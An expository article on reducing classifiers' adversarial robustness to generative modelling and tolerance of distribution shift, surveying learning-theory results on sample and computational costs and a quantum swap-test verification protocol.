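# Reducing adversarial robustness to generative modelling and robustness to distribution shift

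## What is adversarial robustness, and what does it mean to reduce it to other problems?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Modern classifiers are very accurate on ordinary inputs and much less accurate on altered ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best ordinary model labels 99.5% of test images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares it with the most robust model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. That model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, a change people hardly notice. The 75.28% may overstate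 the model's robustness, because an image counts as safe whenever a standard set of four attacks fails on it, and a better attack might succeed.

Most work on adversarial robustness tries to train better classifiers directly. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness in the Quantum Model*, Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) instead reduced the problem to two established ones. They proved that, if inputs arrive as quantum states, achieving adversarial robustness is no harder than learning a generative model of the data and building a classifier that tolerates a small change in the data distribution.

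### Learning from samples

Inputs come from some space of possibilities: real numbers, strings of n bits, images. Each input x has a correct label g(x), which is 0 or 1 in the simplest case. The world supplies inputs at random according to a probability distribution D, the true distribution, which nobody knows. A learning algorithm sees some examples from D with their correct labels and outputs a classifier f. The inputs on which f is wrong form its error set,

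E = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x)},

and the standard risk of f is D(E), the probability that an input drawn from D lands in that set.

The usual theory of when this works is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As Gourdeau (2023) explains in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, "approximately" means that the classifier may have a small risk, up to some level α. "Probably" means that the learner may fail altogether with a small probability δ, because its examples were unrepresentative. The sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to meet a given α and δ.

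Thresholds on a line are the standard first example. Inputs are numbers, and the correct label is 1 below some unknown cut-off and 0 above it. The learner picks any cut-off that fits its examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that log(2/δ)/α examples, rounded up, are enough for risk at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the shape of D. The proof uses two intervals, one just to the left of the true cut-off and one just to the right, each with probability α under D. If at least one example lands in each interval, the learner's cut-off falls between those two examples, so its risk is at most α. The chance that m independent examples all miss a given interval is (1 − α)^m, which is at most e^(−αm). The chance that they miss either interval is therefore at most 2e^(−αm), which is at most δ once m reaches log(2/δ)/α. For a risk of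 1% with 95% confidence, 369 examples are enough.

Sample complexity is determined by the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It can't be determined by the number of classifiers in the class, since there are infinitely many thresholds. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but with two points they can't give 0 to the left one and 1 to the right one. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. When some member of the class fits the data perfectly, the sample complexity grows like d/α, up to a logarithmic factor.

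These guarantees hold for any D, but as Gourdeau points out, they require the classifier's later inputs to come from the same D as its training examples. Adversaries and ordinary changes in the world both violate that condition.

### Adversarial examples and robust risk

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Gourdeau reproduces a well-known case from a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, in which a small change to a photograph of a school bus makes a neural network label it an ostrich. The attack happens after training and does not change the classifier.

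A theory of such attacks has to fix which changes the adversary may make. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, writes U(x) for the perturbation set of x, the set of inputs that an adversary may substitute for it. The usual choice is a ball: everything within distance ε of x, in some chosen measure of distance. The robust risk is the probability that the adversary can succeed on an input drawn from D,

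R_ε(f) = P[some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ g(x′)] = D(E + B_ε).

Here E + B_ε is the error set expanded to include all points within ε of an error. Setting ε to 0 gives the standard risk.

This is one of three definitions. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by whether f(x′) has to match the correct label of the changed input, the correct label of the original input, or the classifier's own answer on the original. The definitions agree if small changes never alter the correct label and the classifier was right on the original input, which is roughly the case for photographs. Elsewhere they can disagree. For example, a threshold classifier that has found the cut-off exactly has no errors, so its robust risk by the formula above is zero. Montasser's definition requires the classifier to keep giving the original input's label, so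 every x within ε of the cut-off counts as a failure, because the adversary can push it across. The formula above is the one that fits the 2021 result, which is based on error sets.

In one dimension, expanding the error set to include nearby points adds little risk. Suppose D is uniform between 0 and 1, the true cut-off is 0.50 and the learner chose 0.51. The standard risk is 1%. An adversary who can move inputs by up to 0.01 can cause an error on any input between 0.49 and 0.52, so the robust risk is 3%.

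When inputs have many dimensions, a small perturbation can greatly increase a classifier's risk. Let the inputs be strings of 10,000 fair random bits, and let the distance between two strings be the number of places where they differ. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly on the strings with 4,883 ones or fewer. The number of ones in a random string averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the standard risk is about 1%. But half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and an adversary can move any of these into the error set by turning at most 117 ones into zeros. Changing up to 1.2% of the bits therefore raises the risk from 1% to 50%. With up to 234 changes, the risk rises to about 99%.

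That error set was the best one possible for robustness. Diochnos and colleagues used the classical result that, among sets of bit strings of a given size, ball-shaped sets grow the least when you add every string within a given number of bit changes. Therefore, for any classifier with a 1% risk on uniformly random n-bit strings, about 1.17√n bit changes are enough to raise the risk to 50%, and about 2.34√n are enough to raise it to 99%, when n is large. These changes become a negligible share of the input as n grows.

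*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports the same thing in trained neural networks. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search stayed on the spheres, so D could have produced these inputs, but they were too rare for random testing to find.

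Photographs are not uniformly distributed over such simple spaces, and how far the geometry explains real attacks is uncertain. Diochnos and colleagues state that the bounds proved up to then, including their own, do not cover distributions that generate images or voices. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, similarly concludes that this mechanism probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The geometric examples do show that a low standard risk does not by itself keep the robust risk low.

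### Generative models, distribution shift and two distances

A generative model is a learned procedure that produces new samples from an approximation of D. One example is a program that outputs new, plausible faces after processing many photographs of faces. Unlike classification, generative modelling doesn't need or produce labels. The threshold learner above, by contrast, can succeed with 369 examples while learning only roughly how D spreads its inputs along the line. Barooti and colleagues regard the two tasks as incomparable in general, and think it reasonable to expect that generative modelling needs more examples in some settings.

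Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution D that the training examples come from and the distribution D′ that the classifier's inputs come from in use. For example, a classifier might be trained on summer photographs and then used in winter. If only the frequency of inputs changes, and each input keeps its correct label, the shift is a covariate shift. The error set E then stays the same, but the risk changes from D(E) to D′(E). The classifier is robust to the shift if these two risks are close.

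An adversary also causes a distribution shift. In the bit-string example, the altered strings have a distribution D′, which gives probability 50% to an error set that had probability 1% under D. This shift is large even though each string changed very little.

To say how large a shift is, or how good a generative model is, takes a distance between distributions. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

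which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The input lands in E" is such an event, so D′(E) can exceed D(E) by at most TV(D, D′). A classifier with a risk of 1% under D has a risk of at most 6% under any D′ at total variation distance 0.05. Every classifier gets this guarantee for free, although five extra percentage points are a lot next to one.

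The 2021 theorem uses the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities:

d_H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² ).

Expanding the square gives a form that is easier to compute, d_H² = 1 − Σₓ √(P(x)Q(x)). Both distances are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, and they bound each other:

d_H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 · d_H.

If one coin lands heads with probability 50% and another with probability 60%, the total variation distance between them is 0.1. Their Hellinger distance d_H is about 0.071, since d_H² = 1 − (√(0.5 · 0.6) + √(0.5 · 0.4)) ≈ 0.0051. For a coin that never lands heads and one that does so 10% of the time, the total variation distance is still 0.1, but the Hellinger distance is about three times as large as for the first pair.

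| Chance of heads | d_H | d_H² | TV | √2 · d_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 60% | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0% against 10% | 0.227 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.320 |

Telling P from Q with error probability δ takes a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ)/d_H², where d_H is the Hellinger distance between them, a known result cited in *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (Suresh, 2020). By that rule, the 50% and 60% coins need about ten times as many tosses as the 0% and 10% coins. Direct calculation agrees reasonably well. A single head rules out the 0% coin, and 29 tosses without a head rule out the 10% coin with 95% confidence. Separating a 50% coin from a 60% coin with the same confidence takes roughly 270 tosses.

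The inequality also shows that Hellinger distance is more demanding than total variation. If d_H is small, total variation is also small, and any classifier's risk changes by at most √2 · d_H. A bound on total variation gives a much weaker bound on d_H. A generative model within total variation 0.01 of D could still be at Hellinger distance 0.1.

### What a reduction proves

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns any solution of B into a solution of A, so A is no harder than B. For example, finding the median of a list of numbers reduces to sorting the list, because the median is the middle entry of the sorted list. A may also be easier than B, as it is here, since there are faster ways to find the median without sorting.

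*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) traces reductions in learning theory to the 1980s, when the typical reduction translated a class of classifiers that people wanted to learn into one they already knew how to learn. Montasser similarly reduces robust learning to ordinary learning, using a wrapper procedure that calls a non-robust learner as a subroutine and, under suitable conditions, produces a robust classifier. The procedure requires a perturbation set specified in advance. The 2021 reduction needs no perturbation set and uses different components.

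If A reduces to B, any later advance on B carries over to A without further work. Also, if someone proves that A is hard, B must be hard too, and where B consists of two problems, they cannot both be easy. The reduction does not solve A, and it gives no reason to think that B has a solution. In learning, solutions are only approximate, so a useful reduction must specify how much error in A results from an error in solving B, and how many extra examples or how much extra computation the translation takes.

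It is easy to write a reduction that is correct but useless, such as reducing robust classification to knowing the correct label of every possible input. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) raises a less obvious concern, that a reduction may turn a problem into subproblems that nobody can solve well. Barooti and colleagues partly address this concern by using two subproblems that researchers were already working on for other reasons, generative modelling and distribution shift. However, the theorem requires a generative model that is close to D in Hellinger distance, which is stricter than requiring its samples to look convincing.

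## Why does robustness not follow from ordinary learning theory?

The basic method in ordinary learning theory is to choose a class of classifiers and output the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The natural robust version also specifies a set of allowed perturbations, and counts a training example as a mistake if any of them makes the classifier get it wrong. Most practical defences approximate this with adversarial training, which attacks each training example and then trains on the altered version.

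Training a classifier to be robust works much less well than ordinary training. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so a robust classifier for photographs probably exists. Theorists have therefore mostly studied how many examples and how much computation are needed to find one.

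### Robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a gap between the data needed for ordinary and robust generalization in a simple setting. An input is a list of n real numbers, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre θ, and inputs labelled −1 form the same cloud around −θ. The centre θ has length √n, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Each cloud has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and σ may be as large as a constant times n^(1/4). The adversary may change every coordinate of an input by up to ε, and succeeds if the classifier does not give the altered input the original input's label.

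One example is enough for a low standard risk. The learner multiplies the example x by its label to get a list of weights w, and labels each new input by the sign of the weighted sum of its coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier has a standard risk of at most 1% with high probability. For a robust risk of at most 1%, the learner can average the weights over m examples, where

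m ≥ c · ε²√n

for some constant c and any ε between ¼n^(−1/4) and ¼. No other method does much better. When σ is proportional to n^(1/4) and the learner has fewer than about ε²√n / log n examples (again up to a constant), the expected robust risk of every learning algorithm is at least ½(1 − 1/n). Always giving the same label would do about as well.

The gap arises because w is the true centre plus noise. On an ordinary input, the errors in the n weights mostly cancel, but an adversary can push each coordinate in whichever direction reduces the classifier's margin, so the errors add up. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and noise makes that sum large. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise and therefore the sum.

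For a numerical instance, suppose each coordinate of the centre is +1 or −1, n is 10,000, σ is 6 and ε is 0.25. The adversary's changes are tiny next to the noise. A single example gives a standard risk of about 0.3% and a robust risk of roughly 70%, although a classifier that knew the centre would have a robust risk of practically zero. Direct calculation for the averaging learner gives these figures as n grows:

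| Coordinates n | Noise σ | Standard risk, one example | Robust risk, one example | Examples for 1% robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.3% | about 70% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 23 |
| 100,000,000 | 60 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | about 170 |

The lower bound holds even if the adversary applies one fixed change to each class, chosen without looking at the classifier. A learner with too few examples is therefore also vulnerable to a distribution shift that moves each class by a small, constant amount.

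Whether robustness needs more examples than standard accuracy depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1. One example is again enough for low standard risk, and classifiers that use a weighted sum again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the adversary's changes, so it needs only one example to be robust. This may be why adversarial training did so well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white. It reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, compared with 47% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was about 50 points higher on the training images than on new ones. Later defences narrowed that gap, partly by training on generated images.

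Bubeck and colleagues think a shortage of examples is not the main problem. They proved that if D is one of M possible distributions, and each has a robust classifier, a learner can find a nearly robust one by trying all M classifiers on a number of examples proportional to log M. Schmidt and colleagues' setting has essentially 2^n possible centres, so a number of examples proportional to n is enough. Bubeck and colleagues also showed that if the data resemble the output of a neural-network generative model with k weights in ℓ layers, k · ℓ examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner does not have to train the generative model, but trying every candidate classifier may take exponential time.

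### The learner may have to leave its class

Learning theorists usually want guarantees that hold for every D. Finite VC dimension gives such a guarantee for standard risk. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that it also gives one for robust risk, but only if the learner is allowed to output a classifier from outside the class. A learner that always outputs a classifier from the class is called proper, and some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper robust learner.

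The counterexample starts with 3m inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class has one classifier for each choice of m of these inputs. Each classifier labels all 3m inputs +1, but it has a weak spot next to each of its m chosen inputs, a single point in that input's perturbation set that it labels −1. No two classifiers share a weak spot. The VC dimension of the class is at most 1, because two weak spots of the same classifier always get the same label, and weak spots of different classifiers never both get −1.

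Now let D be uniform over 2m of the inputs, all correctly labelled +1. One classifier in the class has all its weak spots next to the other m inputs, so its robust risk is zero. A proper learner has to find this classifier from m examples, which include at most half of the inputs that D uses. Any classifier it chooses has m weak spots, and at least half of the inputs the learner has not seen belong to D. The learner's robust risk is therefore at least 1/4 on average over the possible choices of D. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every m into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples. The classifier that always answers +1 is perfectly robust for all these distributions, but it is not in the class.

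They also gave a learner that outputs a majority vote over members of the class, and proved that it robustly learns every class of finite VC dimension d, for any perturbation set. But their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a bound linear in d for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, with a learner whose output is at least similar to a member of the class.

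The exponential bound for the original problem fell in 2026. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) replaced it with a linear one, using bagging, which trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that a number of examples proportional to

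(d + log(1/δ)) / α

is enough for robust risk α with probability 1 − δ, if some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. Otherwise the α in the denominator becomes α², and the learner comes within α of the best robust risk in the class. Both bounds match ordinary learning, so in the worst case over distributions robustness costs no extra examples. This is compatible with the Gaussian example. Weighted sums of n coordinates have VC dimension n, so the worst-case guarantee already asks for far more than √n examples. The distribution of Schmidt and colleagues is one where ordinary learning is unusually cheap and robust learning is not.

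These theorems require an altered input to keep the original input's label. Gourdeau proved that, under the error-set definition used in the 2021 reduction, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every D, even when the adversary can change only one bit. To see why, suppose two possible labelling rules agree on an input x but disagree on a neighbouring input z, and D always produces x. The learner never sees the correct label of z, so under one of the two rules its classifier is wrong on z and has a robust risk of 100%.

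That D is artificial, but robust learning can require many examples on natural distributions too. Gourdeau considered rules of the form "all of these particular bits are 1" on uniformly random strings. If the adversary can change ρ bits, the number of examples needed grows at least like 2^ρ, which is about a million for 20 bits. A learner gets little information from D about inputs that are rare under D, and an adversary can send those inputs.

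### A robust classifier can be hard to compute

Having enough examples doesn't help if no algorithm can process them in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks in which ordinary learning is easy and a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can learn one under one of two assumptions.

The first assumption restricts the learner to statistical queries. Such a learner submits a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average under D, with an error of up to τ, but never sees individual examples. Many standard methods work this way, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The theorem gives a task in n dimensions where a polynomial number of examples is enough to find a classifier robust to changes of length (log n)^0.49, while typical inputs have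 length around √n. On this task, a statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to become robust to changes of just a fixed small length ε, even when τ is exponentially small.

In the construction, both classes have the same n-dimensional Gaussian distribution except within a randomly chosen subspace of much lower dimension. Within that subspace, their distributions are well separated, but both are designed to match the mean, variance and many higher moments of a Gaussian. Anyone who knows the subspace can project an input onto it and classify it robustly. A statistical-query learner has to find the subspace first, which is hard because nearly every query gets the same answer for both classes.

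So far, even ordinary learning is hard. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding a coordinate to each input that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can predict the label from this coordinate, but an adversary who can make changes larger than ρ can erase this difference between the classes.

Some algorithms don't use statistical queries, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues expect their task to defeat these methods too, but could not prove it. Their other construction defeats all efficient algorithms under a cryptographic assumption. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) had already set out this construction separately. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into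 a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one.

In the simplest version, one class consists of random n-bit strings and the other consists of a generator's outputs on n/2-bit seeds. At most 2^(n/2) of the 2^n strings are outputs, so almost every random string is far from every output. A classifier that checks whether a string differs from some output in at most 5% of its bits is therefore correct on nearly all inputs, even after an adversary changes 5% of the bits. But no efficient algorithm can compute this classifier, or any other that beats guessing.

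They switched to the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which has a secret key, to make the robust classifier efficient to run. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, the product of two large primes, and outputs whether each result is odd or even. Someone who knows the primes, which serve as the key, can recognise its outputs. Anyone else would need an efficient way to tell which numbers are squares modulo N, and cryptographers assume that none exists. This assumption applies only to ordinary computers, since a large enough quantum computer could factor N. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

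In the original version, the strings contained the seed, so an adversary who corrupted the seed could stop the efficient classifier from working. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) showed that an error-correcting code fixes this. A more serious limitation is that both constructions are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether natural distributions, such as those of photographs, are hard in the same way.

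### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

Despite these hardness results, one can build a robust learner from an ordinary learner that is good enough. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, introduced the wrapper procedure mentioned earlier. It needs the perturbation set of every training example and assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. The procedure works as follows.

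1. Add every allowed perturbation of every training example to the data, with the original example's label.
2. Give all these points equal weight, draw a small random batch according to the weights, and replace each perturbed point in the batch by the original it came from.
3. Run an inner procedure on the batch, which returns a classifier that is correct on every perturbation of every original in it. The inner procedure adds the perturbations back and calls the ordinary learner repeatedly. After each call it lowers the weight of the points that the new classifier got right, so that later calls concentrate on the mistakes. It ends with a majority vote.
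4. Lower the weights of the points in the full data set that this classifier got right, and go back to drawing a batch.
5. After enough rounds, take a majority vote over a small random selection of the resulting classifiers, and redraw the selection until the vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

Lowering weights in this way is called boosting. It guarantees that at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right on each point, so most of them can be dropped while keeping a correct majority. Because perturbed points are replaced by their originals, a limited number of original examples is enough to reconstruct the final classifier. A classifier that has such a short description and fits all the training data is likely to do well on new data. The number of examples needed therefore does not depend on the size of the perturbation set, whereas earlier reductions needed more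 examples as the set grew.

The number of calls to the ordinary learner does depend on the number of possible perturbations. If each example has at most |U| perturbations, the procedure makes on the order of (log m + log |U|)² calls for m examples, and Montasser and colleagues proved that every such reduction sometimes needs a number of calls proportional to log |U|. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an adversary who can shift each value up or down by as many as 8 steps has up to 17^3072 options. The logarithm of that is about 8,700 and its square is about 76 million, so the bound on the number of calls is large but finite. However, the procedure's first step requires listing all the perturbations, which is impossible. Montasser and colleagues suggest replacing the list with a subroutine that samples perturbations according to given weights, if such a subroutine can be built.

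The reduction does not contradict the hardness results, because it requires an ordinary learner that succeeds on every distribution consistent with the class, including the reweighted ones that boosting creates. The easy learner in the tasks of Bubeck and colleagues does not meet this requirement, because it uses only the coordinate that reveals the label, and that coordinate is useless on the perturbed points.

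### Who chooses the perturbation set?

All these methods take the perturbation set as given, but any precise choice is somewhat arbitrary in practice. The set should contain the changes that don't alter what a person sees in the image. Głuch and Urbanke pointed out in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that nobody has formally defined these changes, and that people expect a classifier to learn them from data. Researchers use limits on the size of changes, or sets of rotations and shifts, as stand-ins. Głuch and Urbanke cite Tramèr and Boneh, who argued in 2019 that defences often overfit to one such set and leave the classifier basically undefended against other attacks. A theorem for one perturbation set similarly gives no guarantee about changes outside it.

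One response is to design learners that don't need a description of the set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) proposes this for sets such as "images that are indistinguishable to the human eye". The learner still needs some access to the adversary. In the 2020 paper, Montasser and colleagues considered a perfect attacker that receives a classifier and an example, and either returns an allowed change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. A reduction that uses only this attacker and an ordinary learner may have to call the attacker |U| times, which is 17^3072 for the CIFAR-10 image.

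Fewer attacks are needed if the ordinary learner is an online learner, which processes examples one at a time and makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that fits the class. About 2(M/α) · log(M/δ) attacks are then enough, however large the perturbation set is. But few classes have a small M. Even thresholds on a line have no finite mistake bound, because a sequence of examples can get ever closer to the cut-off and make the learner wrong every time. Real attack programs, unlike the perfect attacker, can also fail to find a harmful change that exists.

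### Learning from counterexamples

Głuch and Urbanke, two of the three authors of the 2021 reduction, tried dropping the perturbation set altogether. They compared two ways of learning. In the ordinary one, the learner gets random examples from D. In the other, it presents a classifier to a teacher, who returns a random input from D on which that classifier is wrong. For a class of VC dimension d, ordinary learning can take a number of examples proportional to d/α to reach standard risk α. Głuch and Urbanke proved that with counterexamples,

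(d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/α)

are enough, up to a constant, so the dependence on 1/α is exponentially better.

The idea is to halve the error repeatedly. Given a classifier with error set E, about d counterexamples are enough to find a second classifier that is right on at least half of E. Using the first classifier outside E and the second inside E would halve the risk, and log(1/α) such rounds would reduce the risk to α. The learner can't do this directly because E is unknown, and if E were known, the learner could correct every error by flipping the first classifier's answers there.

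Their algorithm uses a modified majority vote instead. Each new classifier trains on counterexamples to the current vote and on points the vote already gets right, so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. To find the latter, the learner flips the vote's answers wherever its margin has a particular value, then queries the teacher for counterexamples to the flipped version. The algorithm also caps the vote's margin, because otherwise the vote could become increasingly confident in wrong answers in some regions.

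The ninth power makes the proved bound weak in practice. With logarithms to base 2 and constants left out, log⁹(1/α) is about a billion at α = 0.001, while 1/α is 1,000. The new bound falls below 1/α only when α is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Głuch and Urbanke believe the true dependence is log(1/α), which would be about 10 at α = 0.001.

Głuch and Urbanke turn the theorem into a statement about robustness by letting an adversary play the teacher. After about d · log⁹(1/α) rounds, with probability at least 2/3, either the learner has a classifier with standard risk at most α, or in some round the adversary failed to produce inputs distributed like D's own errors. An adversary who can't learn the task to within α from that many examples must therefore have failed against at least one of the classifiers. This argument needs no perturbation set, but it counts an adversary who keeps producing the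 same few errors as having failed, although those errors may be harmful. Even if the learner reaches standard risk α, an adversary may still be able to move many ordinary inputs into the small remaining error set. Głuch and Urbanke write that the result is not a provable defence in real-world settings.

Some experimental evidence supports learning from realistic counterexamples. In 2019, Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a generative model for each class and searched its outputs for images that fooled the current classifier, which kept the adversarial examples close to the true distribution. Głuch and Urbanke repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For most training-set sizes, training on such images gave a lower standard risk than ordinary training or standard adversarial training. The success rate of the same kind of attack also fell faster as the training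 set grew. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the search may favour some errors over others instead of sampling them as D would.

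## How does the reduction to a generative model and a shift-tolerant classifier work?

Barooti and colleagues require the adversary to show that the submitted inputs come from the true distribution D, or at least from a distribution D^A close to it, instead of limiting how far the adversary can move each input. If the inputs came from D exactly, the classifier would err on them as often as on ordinary inputs, even if the adversary had replaced every input with a completely different one. Its risk under attack would therefore equal its standard risk.

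You can't tell from an ordinary string of bits how someone chose it, so the inputs in the 2021 model are quantum states. The adversary becomes a prover, who may cheat, and the learner becomes a verifier, who has to determine whether the prover is honest.

### Quantum samples

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has an amplitude α for 0 and an amplitude β for 1, and physicists write its state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Afterwards the qubit holds the result, so a measurement yields one bit and destroys the amplitudes.

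A state of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2^n strings of n bits. Measuring all the qubits gives string x with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, which physicists call the Born rule. The quantum sample of a distribution D is the state

|ψ_D⟩ = Σₓ √D(x) |x⟩,

so measuring it gives one ordinary sample from D. For example, if D gives the string 00 with probability 64% and 11 with probability 36%, its quantum sample is 0.8|00⟩ + 0.6|11⟩.

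Amplitudes can also be negative or complex. The state 0.8|00⟩ − 0.6|11⟩ gives the same results with the same probabilities. *Encoding Numerical Data for Generative Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of measurement can't detect the difference in sign. Other operations can, including the test the verifier uses below.

The overlap of two states measures how similar they are. For real amplitudes, it is the sum over all strings of one state's amplitude times the other's. For the quantum samples of two distributions P and Q, the overlap is

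⟨ψ_P|ψ_Q⟩ = Σₓ √(P(x)Q(x)) = 1 − d_H(P, Q)².

This is why the theorem uses the Hellinger distance.

### The protocol

The prover receives a copy of |ψ_D⟩ from nature in place of each ordinary input and may do anything with it. The verifier has finished training, possibly on ordinary samples, and has a classifier f and a generative model. The model is a quantum circuit C, a list of elementary operations that turns n zeros into the quantum sample of some distribution D_C. The model error η is the Hellinger distance between D_C and D, and the verifier needs to know an upper bound on it.

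If the verifier has a quantum computer, the protocol is as follows.

1. The prover sends n qubits.
2. The verifier flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the verifier measures the qubits and stores the resulting string as an input.
4. On tails, the verifier runs C to make a fresh copy of |ψ_{D_C}⟩, compares it with the prover's state using a swap test, and records whether the test passed.
5. After N such rounds, the verifier computes the share of tests that passed. If it is below 1 − 2η², the verifier rejects everything. Otherwise the stored strings go to the classifier.

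The verifier can't both test a state and use it as an input, because doing either destroys the state. But the prover has to send each state before the coin flip, so it can't send good states to the tests and bad ones to the classifier.

### The swap test

Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues, in *Quantum fingerprinting*, used the swap test to check whether two unknown quantum states |a⟩ and |b⟩ are the same. It needs one extra qubit, the control. The verifier first puts the control into the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, then swaps |a⟩ and |b⟩ if the control is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. Since the control is in a superposition of both values, the result is a superposition of swapped and unswapped:

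(|0⟩|a⟩|b⟩ + |1⟩|b⟩|a⟩)/√2.

A Hadamard gate on the control, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, then gives

½|0⟩(|a⟩|b⟩ + |b⟩|a⟩) + ½|1⟩(|a⟩|b⟩ − |b⟩|a⟩).

The verifier measures the control, and the test passes if the result is 0. If |a⟩ and |b⟩ are the same, the second bracket is zero and the test always passes. In general, it passes with probability ½(1 + |⟨a|b⟩|²). If the prover sends the quantum sample of D^A, the overlap with the model's state is 1 − d_H², so

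P(pass) = ½(1 + (1 − d_H²)²),

where d_H is the Hellinger distance between D^A and D_C. For small distances, the test fails with probability about d_H².

| Distance between D^A and D_C | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.75% |
| 0.1 | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% |
| 1 | 50% |

Changing the signs of some amplitudes does not help a cheating prover, because it leaves the measured inputs the same and cannot increase the overlap. The formula is then an upper limit on the probability of passing.

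A prover who measures |ψ_D⟩ and forwards the resulting string x also does badly, even though x is a genuine sample from D. The test passes with probability ½(1 + D_C(x)), which is barely more than half when D_C is spread over many strings. The protocol therefore rejects honest people who have only ordinary samples from D.

The swap test is fairly weak because even orthogonal states pass it half the time. *The Cost of Certainty* (2025) compares it with the inverse test, which runs the known circuit backwards and checks that every qubit returns to 0. The inverse test always rejects orthogonal states. The verifier here could use this test because it knows C. The prover's state would pass with probability (1 − d_H²)², so small deviations would cause about twice as many failures as in the swap test. The verifier would also need only n qubits instead of 2n + 1.

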